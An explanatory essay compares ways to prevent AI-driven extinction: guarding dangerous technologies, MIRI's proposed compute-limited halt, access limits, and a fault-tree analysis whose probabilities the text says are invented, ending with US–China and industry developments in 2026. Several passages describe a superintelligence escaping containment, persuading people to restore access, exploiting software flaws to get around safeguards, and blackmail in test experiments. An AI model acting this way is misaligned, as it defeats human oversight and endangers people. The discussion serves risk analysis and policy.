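Vermeer writes in Scientific American that reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting heat-trapping chemicals and improving pandemic surveillance is a "surefire" way to lessen the risk of extinction. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological risks at little cost, but they doubt that guarding technologies would be enough. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

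RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war but not by pathogens or industrial gases. Reducing the number of warheads would therefore mainly lower the risk of a collapse, while controls on pathogens and gases address the threats that might kill everyone.

Progress on these measures has been uneven. The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out many substances that destroy the ozone layer, and in 2016 countries extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. But it does not cover sulphur hexafluoride, which traps more than 20,000 times as much heat over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Such rules are also aimed at ordinary industry, and inspectors who check a company's declared production might not find a secret factory.

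In the United States, a 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. It did not apply to suppliers that had no federally funded customers, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it.

### Making the agent safe, or not building it

The case for starting with the agent is that nobody can guard a technology that does not exist yet, and a superintelligence might invent one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from MIRI, give three reasons why defensive technology would not be enough:

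- Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, are cheap to attack with and very hard to defend against.
- Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have better tools first. AI could learn to break into power grids and water systems before anyone has used it to secure them all.
- A superintelligence might create whole new classes of technology, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation.

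They think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. Barnett and Scher similarly argue that "defensive acceleration", the strategy of developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, has to work in every relevant field. If ten dangerous technologies appeared and defenders had a 90% chance of coping with each, they would have only about a 35% chance of coping with all ten.

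This is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but "overwhelmingly likely" goes beyond the evidence, since developing a new weapon might take long enough for people to intervene. Measures aimed at the agent also have to work everywhere, because one company could build an unfriendly superintelligence even if all the others were careful.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, concentrate on making systems safe. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. They also wanted developers to make a "safety case" for each of the most powerful systems, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its risks are acceptable. Aircraft makers already have to do something similar. The burden of proof would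 fall on the developer, so a regulator could act without first showing that a system was dangerous.

They wanted governments to be ready to stop development if a system showed worrying capabilities, but did not call for an immediate halt. Barnett and Scher call the laws, institutions and technical means for stopping development an "Off Switch". They think people who disagree about when to use one should still be able to agree on building it.

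### The dispute over a halt

Scher and colleagues do want a halt, possibly for decades, and have drafted an agreement for one. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that limited the amount of computing used to train an AI system. They measure this in basic arithmetic operations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
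| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden |

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, four times the limit. People could go on using existing models, and developers could still make specialised systems such as those for self-driving cars. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.

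The agreement would also restrict some research, because better methods have reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, in just over four years a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which needs no approval, could produce what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today. Chip controls would then have to cover ever smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes.

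Scher and colleagues think that a halt by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead and some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry, and create powers that a government could abuse. They reply to the concern about abuse that, without the agreement, an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. That danger is serious, but an authoritarian government could still use the agreement's inspections to keep AI for itself.

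Vermeer rejects a shutdown, which he says makes sense only if people care little about the benefits of AI. He says people should not give up these benefits to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". He still supports research on AI safety, partly because it also reduces smaller but more certain harms.

His argument depends on how large the benefits and the risk are. About 60 million people die each year. If a halt lasted 20 years, and the AI it prevented would have averted one in ten of those deaths, the delay would lead to about 120 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a halt that removed a 1.5% risk of extinction would save as many lives, on average, as it lost. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. On these assumptions, only the expert's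 estimate would favour a halt.

The calculation leaves out future generations, whose lives would strengthen the case for a halt. It also assumes that the halt removes the risk, though a halt might only postpone it. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only when conditions had changed, for instance when alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years. If conditions never changed enough, the benefits might never come.

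### Limiting what AI systems can reach

Protection can also aim at the connection between the agent and the technologies, by limiting an AI system's access to dangerous equipment to what its work requires and ensuring that people can revoke that access. Bengio and colleagues include this idea when they say that governments must be prepared to restrict the autonomy of exceptionally capable systems in key roles in society.

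Access limits leave both the technology and the AI available for other uses. A hospital could use an AI system to read scans without letting it order biological materials. Access limits therefore sacrifice fewer benefits than a halt, and they can begin with the few connections that would do the most harm.

But competition gives companies a reason to connect their systems anyway, and limiting a system's direct access does little if people do what it recommends. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that commanders could come to depend on a machine's recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions people must make.

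### One branch of a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to trace a disaster back to its possible causes. An "and" gate joins failures that must all occur for the disaster to happen, so preventing any one of them prevents it. An "or" gate joins failures that are each sufficient to cause the disaster, so engineers must prevent them all.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that repeatedly improves itself. An "and" gate joins six conditions:

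1. An AI can become superintelligent in this way.
2. Somebody builds a seed AI that is able to do it.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The people who try to make its goals safe do not succeed.
5. The AI does not adopt safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

A halt would act on the second condition and alignment research on the fourth. The third condition shows most clearly how the different kinds of protection fit together. Barrett and Baum divide it into a failure to limit the AI's self-improvement and a failure to contain the resulting superintelligence. They join these two failures with "or" in one sentence and "and" in the next. "And" must be right, because a contained superintelligence would have no decisive strategic advantage.

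A superintelligence could be uncontained because its developers never tried to contain it or because it escaped. Review boards could deal with the first problem by requiring every project to use some form of containment, though they might miss a secret project. Isolating the AI, or having other AI systems restrain it, could deal with the second.

Barrett and Baum mention that the rest of society could also take measures to contain an AI, but they do not model these measures, so their tree omits safeguards on weapons and laboratories. The table adds such safeguards as a third row. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, and the ones here are invented.

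| What has to go wrong once a seed AI exists | Chance, given the rows above | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody limits its self-improvement successfully | 50% | Measures on the agent, such as limits on its computing power |
| Nobody contains it (20%), or it escapes from people who try (50%) | 60% | Measures on access, such as isolation |
| It finds a sufficiently powerful technology unguarded (40%), or invents one (20%) | 52% | Measures on tools, such as fewer warheads |

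Multiplying the three rows gives a 15.6% chance that the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. The third row treats finding a technology and inventing one as independent.

Better safeguards that halved the chance of finding an unguarded technology would reduce the total to 10.8%. Halving the chance of escape would reduce it to 10.4%, and halving the chance in the first row would reduce it to 7.8%. All three together would reduce it to 3.6%. Perfect protection of every existing technology would still leave 6%, because the AI might invent a new one. MIRI objects to relying on defence for this reason, but the example also shows that combining imperfect measures of different kinds can reduce the risk more than perfect protection of known technologies.

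The figure for limiting self-improvement is too favorable. Barrett and Baum list six ways those limits could fail, including rapid software improvement and a gradual increase in hardware, and a measure that blocked one might not block the others. The example also assumes that a measure on one row does not affect the other rows.

The tree leaves out some of the danger too. It covers only an AI that gains a decisive strategic advantage, although a weaker system could kill millions of people. Barrett and Baum also assume in their model that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself.

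### How the measures hold up against a more capable system

Measures that remove something physical, such as dismantling warheads, should lose their value more slowly than measures that depend on detecting lies, such as screening DNA orders.

Pandemic surveillance is somewhere in between. Doctors can notice an unusual illness without knowing who designed the pathogen. But detection saves lives only if people can then slow the spread or treat the disease, and a superintelligence could make both harder.

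Access limits have a similar weakness. A machine could not send signals through a cable that someone had removed, but it might persuade that person to put the cable back. Software rules would be even less reliable, since the machine might find flaws that its developers had missed.

Bengio and colleagues expect AI systems to become able to get around human-designed defences. More powerful defences could use AI, but Bengio and colleagues say researchers would first have to learn how to make that AI safe and aligned. Beyond some level of capability, protecting the technologies would therefore depend on having solved at least part of the problem of making the agent safe.

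Alignment might hold up well, because a system that shared people's goals would not try to get around their safeguards. But, as with the blackmail experiments, good behaviour in a test may not show that training has succeeded.

A halt stops people from building a superintelligence, so nobody has to outwit one, but it has to come early enough. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous system exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones. If copies have spread around the world, an Off Switch might no longer work. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. If that is right, there is still time to act.

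The distinction between agents and tools becomes less clear here. Sotos observes in a footnote that the best defence against a superintelligence would be a civilisation without the material means to build one. Those means include advanced chips, so his case for guarding tools, taken to its extreme, comes close to MIRI's proposal. He presents this only as the logical limit of his argument, whereas Scher and colleagues want governments to adopt the proposal.

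### What governments and developers had adopted by late 2026

No government had agreed to a halt like the one MIRI proposed. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for one did not exist. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. According to VOA, President Trump said the same month that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, but also that people had to watch it carefully.

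Trump's officials use "superintelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence in general, which can make their agreements sound more ambitious than they are. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

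War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) explains that confidence-building arrangements between the two countries cannot be enforced or verified and would not restrain AI development in either one. It compares them to the voluntary measures of the Cold War, which aimed to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. They might therefore help if a machine tried to deceive one government into attacking the other, but they would not stop anyone from building such a machine.

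The United States and China have made the most progress on limiting AI's access to weapons. In 2024 they agreed on the need to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. Bessent said that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The two countries could also dispute which actions count as "major".

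Existing binding laws regulate advanced AI rather than stop it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is ten times MIRI's limit. The model's developer must then assess and reduce that risk. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

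Developers have mostly made voluntary promises. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses these commitments as part of a proposed slowdown. But promising to admit evaluators is a weaker commitment than promising to stop if they find something dangerous. Axios reports that investors are pressing leading companies to build quickly, and that plans to go public could add to the pressure.

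MIRI's staged version of its agreement also begins with transparency and confidence-building, so the American and Chinese dialogue could become a first step towards it. The later stages would require each country to let inspectors see its chips, which the dialogue does not provide for.
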